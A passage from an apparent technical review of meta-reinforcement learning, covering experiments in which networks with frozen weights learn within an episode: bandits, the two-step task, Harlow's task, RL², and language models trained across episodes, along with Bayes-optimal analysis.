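In the second experiment, the two payout rates now always added up to 1, which the network could exploit. The task had four versions. The rates were 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy version, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium version, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard version. In the uniform version, the first arm's rate could be anything between 0 and 1.

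With linked arms, a loss on one arm is as strong a sign that the other is better as a win on the other would be. Let k be the number of results that favour the first arm (its own wins and the other arm's losses) minus the number that favour the second. In the medium task, each result that favours the first arm is three times as likely if that arm is better, so the odds that it is better are 3^k to 1. The odds are 9^k to 1 in the easy task and 1.5^k to 1 in the hard one. To be at least 90% sure which arm is better, an agent therefore needs a net lead of one result in the easy task, two in the medium task and six in the hard task.

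The researchers trained networks on each linked version and on independent arms, then tested every network on every task. Networks trained on any linked version had lower regret on linked tasks than the network trained on independent arms, but did worse on independent arms.

The second result occurs because an agent that relies on k treats a run of wins on one arm as proof that the other is bad. Suppose the arms are independent and pay 80% and 95% of the time. If the agent starts on the 80% arm and switches only when k favors the other arm, it has about a three-in-four chance of never trying the better one.

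This comparison is also evidence that the networks store their learning rule in their weights. All the networks had the same architecture, and the researchers reset their states before each test. On the same problems, some networks treated a loss on one arm as a sign that the other was better, and some apparently didn't. The networks differed only in their training, and therefore in their weights.

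The networks also transferred between linked tasks to some extent. Those trained on the easy or medium version did well on the uniform version, and on the hard version they did about as well as the network trained on it, or slightly better. The best policy is the same in all four versions. Both arms are equally informative, so the agent has no reason to explore and should play whichever arm k favours. This rule doesn't depend on the exact payout rates, so a network that had learned it from the easy task could use it unchanged on the others. Wang and colleagues see the transfer as generalisation beyond the training distribution, which is true of the payout rates but not of the best policy.

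It is odd that the network trained on the hard version transferred relatively poorly, because if it had fully learned the best policy for its own task, it would also have had the best policy for the easy one. The researchers suggest that it may have learned a more constrained algorithm because the hard problem was difficult to solve. This seems plausible, since a reward in the hard task carries little information early in training about which arm is better.

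Networks trained on linked arms did about as well as Gittins indices on linked tasks. The indices are a weaker standard here than in the first experiment, because the arms are no longer independent. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains that the strategy is optimal when the options are independent. A player using separate indices learns nothing about the second arm from a loss on the first. In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared two networks on arms that paid 25% and 75% of the time. The network trained on linked arms found the better arm faster than the one trained on independent arms.

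### Paying for information

The third experiment required the agent to give up reward to learn something, which is never necessary with linked arms. It had eleven arms with fixed payouts and episodes of only five trials. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random each episode, was the target and paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid a tenth of the target's number, so a payout of 0.2 meant that the target was arm 2.

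On the first trial, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, while any of the others pays 1.4 on average (nine chances in ten of getting 1, and one of getting 5). Over the whole episode, the order is reversed:

| Strategy | Average total over five trials |
|---|---|
| Choose at random among the first ten arms each time | 7.0 |
| Try the first ten arms one after another until the target turns up, then stay with it | 11.0 |
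| Play the eleventh arm once, then the target four times | 20.55 |

The network learned the third strategy. Thompson sampling followed the second, even with the correct prior, because it only plays arms that might pay the most, and the eleventh arm never does. UCB tries every arm once before comparing them, even if it has already found the target, and five trials are too few to try all eleven.

This is good evidence that the inner loop can differ greatly from general-purpose bandit algorithms. But, as with machines that always pay out either 90% or 10% of the time, most of the relevant knowledge could already be in the weights. The eleventh arm was the informative one in every episode, and its code never changed, so the state only had to record which of the other ten arms was the target. If an experimenter moved the informative arm at test, the trained strategy would presumably fail, because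 the network never had to look for that arm in training.

Training doesn't always find the best policy in harder bandit problems. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, the standard recurrent agent did not learn the best policy for a task called the oracle bandit, but a variant with added prediction modules did.

### Changing payout rates

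In the fourth experiment, the two payout rates again added up to 1, but they changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Fast changes call for a higher learning rate, as with the running average, but the network's only evidence of how fast the rates were changing was its own rewards.

The network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.5, which was the best fixed rate for this mixture of episodes. This version of Thompson sampling may have been at a disadvantage because it assumed that the payout rates drifted in a random walk at one fixed speed. In the example episodes the researchers describe, the rates jump at random moments. If all the episodes were like that, the algorithm modeled the wrong kind of change as well as the wrong speed.

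To estimate the network's own learning rate, the researchers fitted Rescorla–Wagner models to its choices in blocks of ten episodes, each block containing only slow-changing or only fast-changing episodes. Models whose learning rate could vary between blocks fit the choices better than models with a fixed rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, and the fitted rates were higher in the fast-changing episodes. As a check, the researchers applied the same analysis to the choices of the actual Rescorla–Wagner learner, and a varying rate did not improve the fit. Adding a parameter for choices unrelated to the estimated values also improved the fit to the network, which suggests that its rule was not exactly Rescorla–Wagner.

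A fitted learning rate only summarises choices, so it does not establish that the network keeps a separate estimate of how quickly the payouts are changing. In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained a similar network on a task from an experiment with people and found that about 37% of its units tracked the speed of change. The network's effective learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the learning rate used to train its weights. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the effective rates scale changes to an estimate rather than to weights.

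### The two-step task

In the two-step task, unlike in a bandit problem, the agent's action affects the situation it faces next. Neuroscientists designed the task to distinguish two ways of making decisions. A model-free learner keeps track of how much reward has followed each action and repeats the successful ones. A model-based learner knows where each action tends to lead and uses that knowledge to work out which action is best now. Advantage actor-critic is a model-free algorithm, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether it could train a network to behave like a model-based learner.

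Every trial in their version begins in the same state, with a choice between two actions. Action 1 leads to state A with probability 0.75 and to state B with probability 0.25. For action 2, the probabilities are reversed. One of the two states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The more rewarding state changes at random between episodes but stays the same for the ten trials of an episode. If A is the more rewarding state, action 1 is rewarded 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and action 2 is rewarded 30% of the time.

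The original task was less predictable. Its transition probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, it had a second choice after the first, and its payout rates drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed by simulation that planning did not earn more reward in that version. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) found the same, with rewards on 55.8% of trials for a model-free learner and 55.7% for a model-based one. In a simplified version much like the network's task, the model-free learner was rewarded on 59.4% of trials and the model-based learner on 64.9%. A network trained on that kind of task can therefore earn more reward by taking the transitions into account.

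The standard analysis measures the stay probability, which is how often an agent repeats its first action on the next trial. Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent chooses action 1, unexpectedly lands in state B and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose action 1 again because that action was followed by a reward. A model-based learner raises its estimate of B's value and switches to action 2, which usually leads there.

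| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | stay | stay |
| Rare transition, reward | stay | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | stay |

With its weights frozen, the network behaved in a way that the field usually classes as model-based, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it.

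Akam and colleagues had already shown that other strategies can produce this pattern. In their simplified task, even a plain model-free learner, which ignores transitions, can appear in the statistics to respond to them. A reward after a common transition usually follows a correct choice, and agents mostly choose correctly when they already strongly prefer that action. They are then likely to repeat it because of that preference, whatever happened on the trial. Adding a variable for whether the choice was correct removed the false effect. But such a learner still tends to repeat rewarded actions after rare transitions too, so this statistical problem doesn't easily explain a pattern as clear as the network's.

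Their other objection is harder to answer. An agent can learn a habit of choosing action 1 after a win in A or a loss in B, and action 2 after a win in B or a loss in A. They call this strategy reward-as-cue, and it produces the model-based pattern in the table without any look-ahead. A better strategy, which they call latent-state, keeps a running estimate of whether A or B is the good state and has a fixed habit for each case. In their simulations, it earned as much as the model-based learner and had very similar stay probabilities.

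In the network's task, a latent-state strategy is optimal. The problem is equivalent to the easy version of the linked bandit, with the state the agent reaches in place of the arm. A win in A or a loss in B multiplies the odds that A is the good state by nine, and a win in B or a loss in A divides them by nine. Both actions lead to equally informative results, so the agent only has to keep count of them, choosing action 1 when the count favours A and action 2 when it favours B. Because the transition probabilities never changed, the outer loop could store these two rules in the weights. The activations would then hold the count, and no part of the network would need to predict where an action leads.

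Wang and colleagues acknowledge the objection and say they suspect that their network may work in this way. They add that training on more varied tasks might produce something closer to real planning, and they expect meta-learning to yield procedures in a grey area between model-free and model-based. If the transition probabilities were swapped and the frozen network failed to adapt, the result would be hard to interpret, because even a network that planned could have stored its knowledge of the transitions in its frozen weights. The transitions would also have to vary during training, so that the network had to infer them anew each time.

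The 2018 experiments resolved only part of the objection. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a version of the task in which the payout rates changed from time to time, and examined the influence of several past trials instead of just one. They report that the result rules out one alternative, model-free mechanism. An influence lasting several trials is inconsistent with the reward-as-cue strategy, which uses only the last trial. But the latent-state agent also showed an influence that faded gradually over several trials.

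Experiments with mice have run into the same difficulty. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained 18 mice on a two-step task and collected more than 180,000 trials. The mice reacted more strongly to rewards than to missing rewards. Once the researchers included this asymmetry in their models, a model-based learner and a learner that inferred the hidden state both reproduced the choices closely, and the researchers could not distinguish between them with either of two statistical methods.

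Measurements of dopamine, a chemical signal related to reward, did distinguish a standard model-based learner from an agent that infers a single hidden state. The model-based learner updates its estimates of the two second-step states separately, while the agent that infers a hidden state should lower its estimate of one after a reward in the other. The dopamine response followed the second pattern. One could look for the same pattern in the network's value estimate, V. In a related task, where two targets swapped roles, Wang and colleagues found that after the network encountered a change at one target, its signal for the other changed too. This suggests that such networks infer hidden states, though the evidence comes from a different task.

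### Harlow's task

In all these experiments, the options were familiar and only their values were new. For the sixth experiment, Wang and colleagues adapted a 1949 study by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which the objects were new as well. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The objects changed places at random from trial to trial, but the food stayed with the same object. After six trials, he replaced both objects with new ones. At first the monkeys learned slowly with each pair, but after a lot of practice they needed only one trial. Their first choice was a guess, and from then on they chose correctly whether the guess had been right or wrong.

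The network's version used a simulated screen. The network received images of 84 by 84 pixels and could turn its view left or right. It first had to look at a cross in the centre, for a reward of 0.2. Two pictures then appeared, and it selected one by turning towards it. Each episode lasted up to ten trials. One picture was worth 1 and the other −1 throughout the episode, while their positions varied at random. Over ten trials, a perfect agent averages 0 on the first and gets 1 on each of the other nine, for an average total of 9 from the pictures. The training pictures came from a set of 1,000, and the test pictures from another 1,000 that the network had never seen.

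Successful networks chose the correct picture on every trial from the second onwards, whichever one they had chosen first. The weights could not have contained any information about these particular pictures or their values, so the information used to recognise the correct picture on the second trial must have come through the state. In this respect, the experiment is stronger than the bandit tasks with only a few possible cases.

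The network still had little to learn in each episode. It had to remember whether a picture was good or bad, and enough about the picture to recognise it in a new position. The rule in every episode was to select that picture again if it was good and otherwise select the other one. The outer loop had about 100,000 episodes to find this rule. The researchers also report success on a harder version, in which one picture stayed the same throughout the episode and a new one appeared beside it on every trial. The network then had to remember whether to select or avoid the picture that stayed.

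Training often failed. The researchers compared a single LSTM with a stacked one, in which one LSTM feeds into another, and trained each from 100 random starting points. With the best settings, 43% of the stacked networks reached the highest possible performance, compared with 26% of the single ones. In the 2018 version, 14 of 50 networks reached it, and the published learning curves, which resemble those of Harlow's monkeys, average only those 14. In *Meta-RL-Harlow*, an independent programmer, BKHMSI, reproduced the one-trial learning in a simplified, one-dimensional version of the task, but listed the full visual version as still not working and complained of the long training time. This failure may have more to do with computing power than with the original result.

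Mirowski and colleagues had carried out the seventh experiment, which was on navigation. The layout of a maze stayed the same, but the goal moved to a new place in each episode. A stacked LSTM took about 100 steps to find the goal for the first time and about 30 steps on later visits. A network without recurrent connections showed no such improvement. However, that network also received only the current image, without the last action and reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

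### Removing the reward input

When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance on even the easiest linked bandit, and it also fell to chance on the two-step task.

In the two-armed and two-step tasks, no network could have done better than chance under these conditions. The two arms were equally likely to be the better one, as were the two second-step states, and an agent that sees only its own actions, the trial number and the state it has reached cannot tell which is better. The control is still useful, because a score above chance would have meant that the network was getting information about the task by another route.

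Of the three questions about where learning takes place, this control helps answer only where the network stores its knowledge of the current task. The network needed the rewards from the current episode, and because its weights were frozen, only its state could carry that information to later trials. The linked-arm experiment is better evidence about where the network stores its learning rule.

The performance curves for the bandit tasks with independent and linked arms average the five best of 100 randomly chosen combinations of learning rate and discount factor. The researchers selected the five on one half of the 300 test episodes and plotted their performance on the other half, so luck in the selection episodes did not inflate the curves. Five good runs are enough to show that this kind of training can produce a network that learns with frozen weights. Wang and colleagues make the stronger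 claim that the result emerges naturally from the set-up, without special engineering. The plots give less support to that claim because they leave out the other 95 settings.

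## RL² and its successors: how far the learned procedure carries

Wang and colleagues gave their networks one episode per task, but many tasks allow several attempts. Someone who has found the exit of a maze, for example, can walk straight to it from the entrance the next time. Duan and colleagues designed RL² for such tasks. They call a series of episodes in the same task a trial. The network keeps its state from one episode to the next and loses it only when a new trial brings a new task.

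RL² uses a GRU with 256 units. Its inputs are like those of Wang and colleagues' networks, plus a flag that marks the end of an episode. The outer loop maximises the reward from the whole trial, so a poor first episode can be worthwhile if it improves the later ones.

According to Duan and colleagues, the weights encode the "fast" reinforcement learning algorithm, and the activations store its state on the current task. The same division holds for the running average, but it leaves open how general the algorithm in the weights is. A network can do well on new tasks drawn from its training distribution and still fail on other kinds of task. It can also fail because its state is too small for what it has to remember, or because it runs for longer than it did in training.

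### Bandits, random decision problems and mazes

The first tests of RL² used bandits whose payout rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives some of the total rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems. The best-arm column follows from the set-up, because the best of k such arms pays out k/(k + 1) of the time on average.

| Arms | Pulls | Always the best arm | Gittins indices | UCB | Thompson sampling | RL² |
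|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| 5 | 500 | 416.7 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 98.0 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 490.2 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 438.9 |

RL² matched or slightly beat the standard algorithms in most of the shorter bandit problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell well behind. It collected about 51 fewer rewards than always playing the best arm would have, compared with about 27 fewer for Gittins indices.

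To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the choices of the Gittins strategy. The imitator did as well as the Gittins strategy on new problems. So a network of this size can perform at that level with fixed weights, and its state can hold the information it needs (win and loss counts for 50 arms are only 100 numbers). The reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find such weights. The discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed, because it weights a reward 200 pulls later at only 13% of an immediate one, and the benefits of trying out 50 arms come mostly in the long run.

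The choice of outer-loop algorithm can matter a lot. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared a version of RL² trained by advantage actor-critic with one trained by PPO, another standard algorithm. In one set of experiments on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, the actor-critic version averaged success rates between 65% and 79% across three kinds of test, while the PPO version never succeeded. In the same set, neither version averaged more than about 1% on balancing a pole on a cart.

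Duan and colleagues also generated random decision problems with ten states and five actions. Each action in each state had its own average reward and its own probabilities of leading to the other states. Each episode lasted ten steps. With 10 episodes per problem, RL² collected 156.2 in reward on average, against 150.2 for the best established algorithm and 100.1 for random choice. With 100 episodes, RL² fell behind, collecting 1,913.7 against 1,973.9 for the best established algorithm.

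They attribute the early lead to the network having learned to stop exploring sooner. Ten episodes give only 100 steps of experience, far too few to estimate all of a problem's unknowns. They count 140 unknowns, but the set-up as they describe it seems to have 500, since each of the 50 state-action pairs has one average reward and nine free transition probabilities. Because every training trial had the same length, the network could learn to settle for a decent policy, much as the network of Wang and colleagues could take into account when a bandit game would end.

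The third test was a maze that the agent saw as images, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a small penalty for every step. Training used mazes of 5 by 5 cells and two episodes per maze. In testing, Duan and colleagues also tried mazes of 9 by 9 cells and let the agent continue for five episodes.

| Episode | Steps to target, small mazes | Steps to target, large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
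| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

The agent reached the target in at least 95% of episodes in both maze sizes, so the learned procedure carried over to larger mazes and extra episodes. But the agent did best in the second episode in both sizes, and the extra episodes brought no further improvement. Even in the small mazes, it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random starting weights. The sparse reward probably contributed to this variation, because a network that rarely reaches the target gets little training in remembering where it is.

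### Reversed directions and swapped rewards

The same strategy works in small and large mazes. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) tested a case in which the trained behaviour was wrong. A simulated four-legged robot called the ant had to walk to a target, and every target in training was to its right. RL² reached new targets on the right extremely fast. When the target was on the left, it still walked to the right, though more slowly. The slower walk suggests that the unexpected rewards changed the network's state, but the weights did not turn that change into walking left.

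Two methods that change weights on the new task did better. MAML also sent the ant the wrong way after one gradient step, but after ten steps, each based on 8,192 time steps of experience, it outperformed RL². The paper's own method learns a loss function in the outer loop, and the inner loop then trains a new policy from scratch by gradient descent on that loss. Policies trained this way reached the targets on the left.

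RL² does poorly here, but it adapts quickly when its training tasks cover the behavior it needs. On another task, a simulated running robot had to find out whether moving forward or backward earned reward, and training included both directions. RL² solved it almost instantly and beat both of the other methods by a wide margin. So RL² can learn to reverse direction if the training tasks require it. When the training targets were only on the right, the outer loop did not train the network for anything else.

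Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, found the same pattern with a transformer. The frozen ant agent could adapt to either direction after training on both, but did not learn the second direction after training on only one. Kirsch also ran a test that separates knowledge in the weights from knowledge in the state. In a small grid world, collecting a heart gave a reward of 1 and stepping on a trap gave −1. A recurrent network trained there collected hearts from the start of each test. When Kirsch swapped the rewards, the network kept collecting hearts even though each one now gave −1.

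The network's state held at most the positions of the objects. The knowledge that hearts are good was in the weights, where rewards at test could not change it. As with linked bandit arms, this is a sensible result of training, since hearts were always good and checking would have wasted time. But such a network has learned less of a reinforcement learning algorithm than its success on the original task suggests.

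Kirsch compared it with a system whose structure rules out this shortcut. Like the digit-classifying system in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, it consists of tiny recurrent networks with shared parameters, so it cannot have one rule for the input that signals a heart and another for the input that signals a trap. It has to learn which is which from its rewards. In each test it earned almost no reward at first and improved with experience, even with the rewards swapped. It also worked when Kirsch shuffled the order of the inputs and actions in three standard control tasks, while the ordinary recurrent network failed. It starts more slowly than the ordinary network because it has to relearn facts that the ordinary network has in its weights.

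### Widening the range of training tasks

Another way to prevent such shortcuts is to train on so many tasks that the weights cannot store the answers. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made each task from the MNIST digits by multiplying the pixel values by a random matrix and shuffling the labels, so that the scrambled 3s might be labelled 7 in one task and 0 in another. A transformer worked through a sequence of labelled examples from one task, predicting each label before receiving it. They froze its weights at test time.

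A rise in accuracy from the first prediction to the last shows how much the transformer gained from the examples. Kirsch and colleagues measured this rise on training tasks, on new scramblings of the digits, and on scrambled pictures of clothing. They found three kinds of behaviour:

- With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them. It was accurate on them from the first prediction and did not improve.
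- With more tasks, it improved over the sequence, but only on tasks from training. It was using the examples to identify a task it already knew.
- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, it also improved on new scramblings and on clothing.

Only the third would pass a test on unfamiliar tasks, but the second also looks like learning when tested on familiar ones. These results support the worry that a network with frozen weights may only be identifying which known task it is in. They also show that the same architecture and outer loop can produce either behaviour, depending on the number of tasks.

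The resulting procedure is general but not very strong. The transformer was trained on digits. After seeing 99 examples, it labelled the next one correctly 73.7% of the time for digits, 62.2% for clothing and 19.4% for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Guessing would give about 10%. Ordinary gradient descent, with an update after each example, reached 70.3%, 50.8% and 14.8%.

An LSTM trained in the same way scored only 25.4% on digits and 28.1% on clothing. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this to the size of its state. They varied the state size in several architectures and found that those with equally large states performed about equally well, even with very different numbers of parameters. State size matters because everything the network has learned about a new task has to fit into the state, which is small in a standard recurrent network but grows with every example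 in a transformer.

This is a memory limit that appears only when the range of tasks is wide, because learning an unfamiliar classification from scratch requires storing far more than recognizing a familiar task does.

Adding tasks also makes outer-loop training harder. Training on many tasks often stalled for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one example, before performance suddenly improved. More tasks made the stall longer, and some runs were still stuck when training ended. Larger batches shortened the stall, and keeping the label order fixed in part of each batch removed it, apparently because the transformer could first memorise something easy.

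Kirsch later used the same scrambling in reinforcement learning. The training data were histories of simulated ants improving under PPO, with the observations and actions randomly mixed in each history. A transformer learned to predict the actions of later, better versions of the agent from the experience of earlier ones. With its weights frozen, it then improved somewhat with practice on three other simulated machines, including a two-legged runner and a cart with a pole. These tasks are much further from the training task than an ant walking left is. But the outer loop trained the transformer to imitate an existing learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that training on reward alone would find such a general procedure.

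### Running past the training horizon

Duan and colleagues let their maze agent run for five episodes after training on two. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps and then ran them, with frozen weights, for 4,000. In one task, the agent repeatedly searched a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. In another, it had to reach three goals in an unseen maze without knowing which direction each control moved it.

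The researchers' own design, RSM, is a transformer with a fixed-size memory. It keeps up to 32 recent steps in full, along with a summary of everything earlier, stored as four vectors of 256 numbers each. When it has stored 32 steps, it writes a new summary from the old one and those steps, then clears the steps. They compared RSM with a GRU, a transformer that keeps its whole history, and Memo, which periodically adds a new summary and keeps all the old ones. Each score is an average over three training runs and 256 new tasks.

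| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors in a 500-step task | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals in the last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 249.9 kB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| GRU | 3.1 kB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Whole history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Memo | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |

At the length used in training, the four networks found doors almost equally well. Over the longer run, the two with fixed-size memories retained what they had learned, while the two with growing memories deteriorated. The whole-history transformer had nearly 8,000 times as much memory as the GRU but did far worse in the maze. More memory therefore doesn't ensure that a learned procedure keeps working when it runs for longer than it did in training. The growing memories became longer than any used in training, while the GRU's state always had the same form.

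When the researchers wiped the memory at the start of each maze attempt, Memo stopped declining but the whole-history transformer didn't, so something other than the retained records was also harming the transformer.

A fixed-size summary isn't sufficient either. A variant of RSM that added each new summary to the old one, instead of replacing it, did well on the doors (45.2 in the last 500 steps) but fell to 5.0 goals in the maze. Its summaries drifted steadily in one direction and grew to tens of times the magnitude of RSM's. In 4,000 steps, RSM rewrites its summary about 124 times, compared with 15 in a training task, so even a slight bias in each update has time to build up. Tyukin and colleagues had guarded against a similar accumulation of errors in their fixed-weight classifier.

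For finding doors, a much smaller summary was enough, since one list of 256 numbers did about as well as four or sixteen lists. But agents did need a summary. In a corridor where a signal at the first step indicated which way to turn at the end, agents that carried a summary always turned correctly, while agents trained without one did so 51% of the time.

Wang, Xue and colleagues also replaced the summary mid-task with one from a different task, leaving the weights unchanged. On its next attempt, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in the other task. Like swapping h in the running average, this is direct evidence that the state holds the agent's knowledge of the current task.

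In a harder version, the room changed every 500 steps without a reset of the memory. RSM found an average of 9.4 doors per new room and fully recovered in only about a third of the rooms. The GRU found 1.6, the whole-history transformer 0.8 and Memo 0.5. An agent with no summary found 1.9, more than any of these three, so their memories of earlier rooms did not help in the new ones and may have been harmful, although the growing memories were already failing for other reasons.

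Run and Ding (2026) survey this problem in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. In a fixed task, more experience usually provides more evidence. If the task can change, old experience may be out of date, and it may become useful again if the earlier task returns. The agent has to infer which parts of its memory still apply. Run and Ding argue that an average score, even on new tasks, does not show that an agent can do this, and that tests should measure how well it recovers after a change. The dark room results support their argument, since agents with nearly identical scores at 500 steps differed greatly once the room changed.

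### Language models trained across episodes

Several groups have recently applied the idea behind RL² to large language models. In the inner loop, the model makes several attempts at a task with its weights fixed, and a record of the earlier attempts stays in its context, the text it receives as input. The model has already learned a great deal from text before this training begins, unlike the GRU in RL², which started from random weights.

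Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failure the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read on its next attempt. The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

G_t^(n) = g_t^(n) + Σ_{m>n} γ^{m−n} · g_0^(m),

where g_t^(n) is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt and g_0^(m) is the total reward of a later attempt m. With γ = 0.6, their usual value, a success worth 1 on the third attempt adds 0.36 to the return for the first. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such term, because it treats every attempt as separate.

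The table compares their method with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | Meta-RL, first attempt | Meta-RL, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

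On MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained model did worse on its first attempt and much better by the third. We would expect this from a model that had learned to give up some immediate success for information. Both methods used the same number of attempts in training, though meta-RL took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another.

Part of the gain may come from more varied attempts. Ordinary training made the model's attempts more alike, so a second attempt often repeated the first, while the meta-trained model's attempts stayed more varied. Varied attempts succeed more often within three tries even if the model learns nothing from its failures. But the contents of the memory also mattered. Models trained with only the records of earlier attempts solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles, while models trained with only the reflections solved 56.4%. Reflections alone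 did slightly better than both together on all three tasks, so a short summary was at least as useful as the full history, as with RSM.

Jiang and colleagues then trained models on four kinds of household task described in text and tested them on two others. The meta-trained model succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The new tasks use the same world and commands as the training tasks, so they are closer to a larger maze than to a new kind of problem.

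Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used different games for training and testing. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three episodes per game and a reward equal to the number of successes. The test games were mazes and Mastermind. The success rates of the model with 8 billion parameters in the third episode were:

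| Test game | Before training | Ordinary RL | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The meta-trained model also improved from each episode to the next, while the ordinary one levelled off or got worse. A larger version with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

Lin and colleagues regard the test games as substantially different from the training games, which is more convincing for the maze than for Mastermind. In both Mastermind and Wordle, the player infers a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess, so a strategy learned in one could help in the other. The advantage over ordinary training was 38 percentage points in Mastermind and only 10 in the maze. The original model had probably also read about both games. Even so, these language models learned something in meta-training that helped them in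 other games, whereas the RL² ant could not adapt even to a change of direction.

The outer-loop objective determines how heavily training penalizes early failures. Lin and colleagues reward success equally in every episode. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the reward from the final episode, so the model can explore in the earlier ones without penalty. The paper applies this to settings with several agents, where the model has to adapt its strategy to the others. E-RL², an early extension of RL², likewise set the rewards of early episodes to zero during training.

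Lin and colleagues limited each game to three episodes in training so that the full record would fit within the 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) that the Qwen3 models accept. They also tested with three episodes, so it is unknown whether these models would still be improving on a tenth attempt or would deteriorate, as the growing memories did in the maze.

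## What the activations contain: comparisons with Bayes-optimal learners

A network's score is weak evidence of what its state contains, as the dark-room agents showed. In simple tasks, researchers can test the contents more directly by calculating what an ideal learner would have to remember at each step, then checking whether the network's activations hold the same information. The ideal learner is the Bayes-optimal one, which uses the training distribution as its prior and updates its beliefs about the current task after every observation.

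### Why training favours the Bayesian prediction

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2021; first version 2019) explains why training on many tasks should produce such a learner. Its simplest case is prediction. Suppose the training program draws a coin with an unknown bias θ from a distribution P(θ) and tosses it repeatedly. Before each toss, the network gives a probability of heads. Its penalty is the log-loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the coin lands heads and 1.61 if it lands tails.

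If heads comes up with probability p and the network assigns it probability q, the average loss is −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q). This is smallest when the network predicts the true probability, q = p.

In all the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, heads, the network starts in the same state and receives the same four inputs, so it has to make the same prediction whichever coin is in use. Its best prediction is the share of these sequences in which the fifth toss is heads. Coins that favour heads produce this opening more often, so they are over-represented in this group, in the proportion that Bayes' rule gives. The network can therefore learn to match the Bayesian prediction by fitting the frequencies in its training data, without having to apply Bayes' rule to a list of possible coins.

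In symbols, let π(x) be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of its predictions along the way. The average loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x|θ)·[−log π(x)] = −Σ_x P(x)·log π(x),

where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ)·P(x|θ) is the probability of the sequence averaged over all coins. Subtracting the entropy of P, which the network can't change, leaves

Σ_x P(x)·log [P(x)/π(x)].

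This is never negative, and it is zero only when π = P. The best prediction for the next toss is therefore

P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_1, …, x_{t−1})·P(x_t | θ).

A Bayes-optimal learner averages the predictions for each possible coin, weighting each prediction by how probable that coin is after the tosses so far. These weights are the learner's belief state.

The argument assumes that the network can represent this predictor, that it trains on enough tasks, and that training finds the minimum. It also concerns only the outputs. A network that predicts this well must keep a sufficient statistic in its state, but that statistic could be a complete list of past tosses. Ortega and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't enforce the smallest possible summary, and that different random starting weights can lead to different internal mechanisms.

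### The same tosses, two predictions

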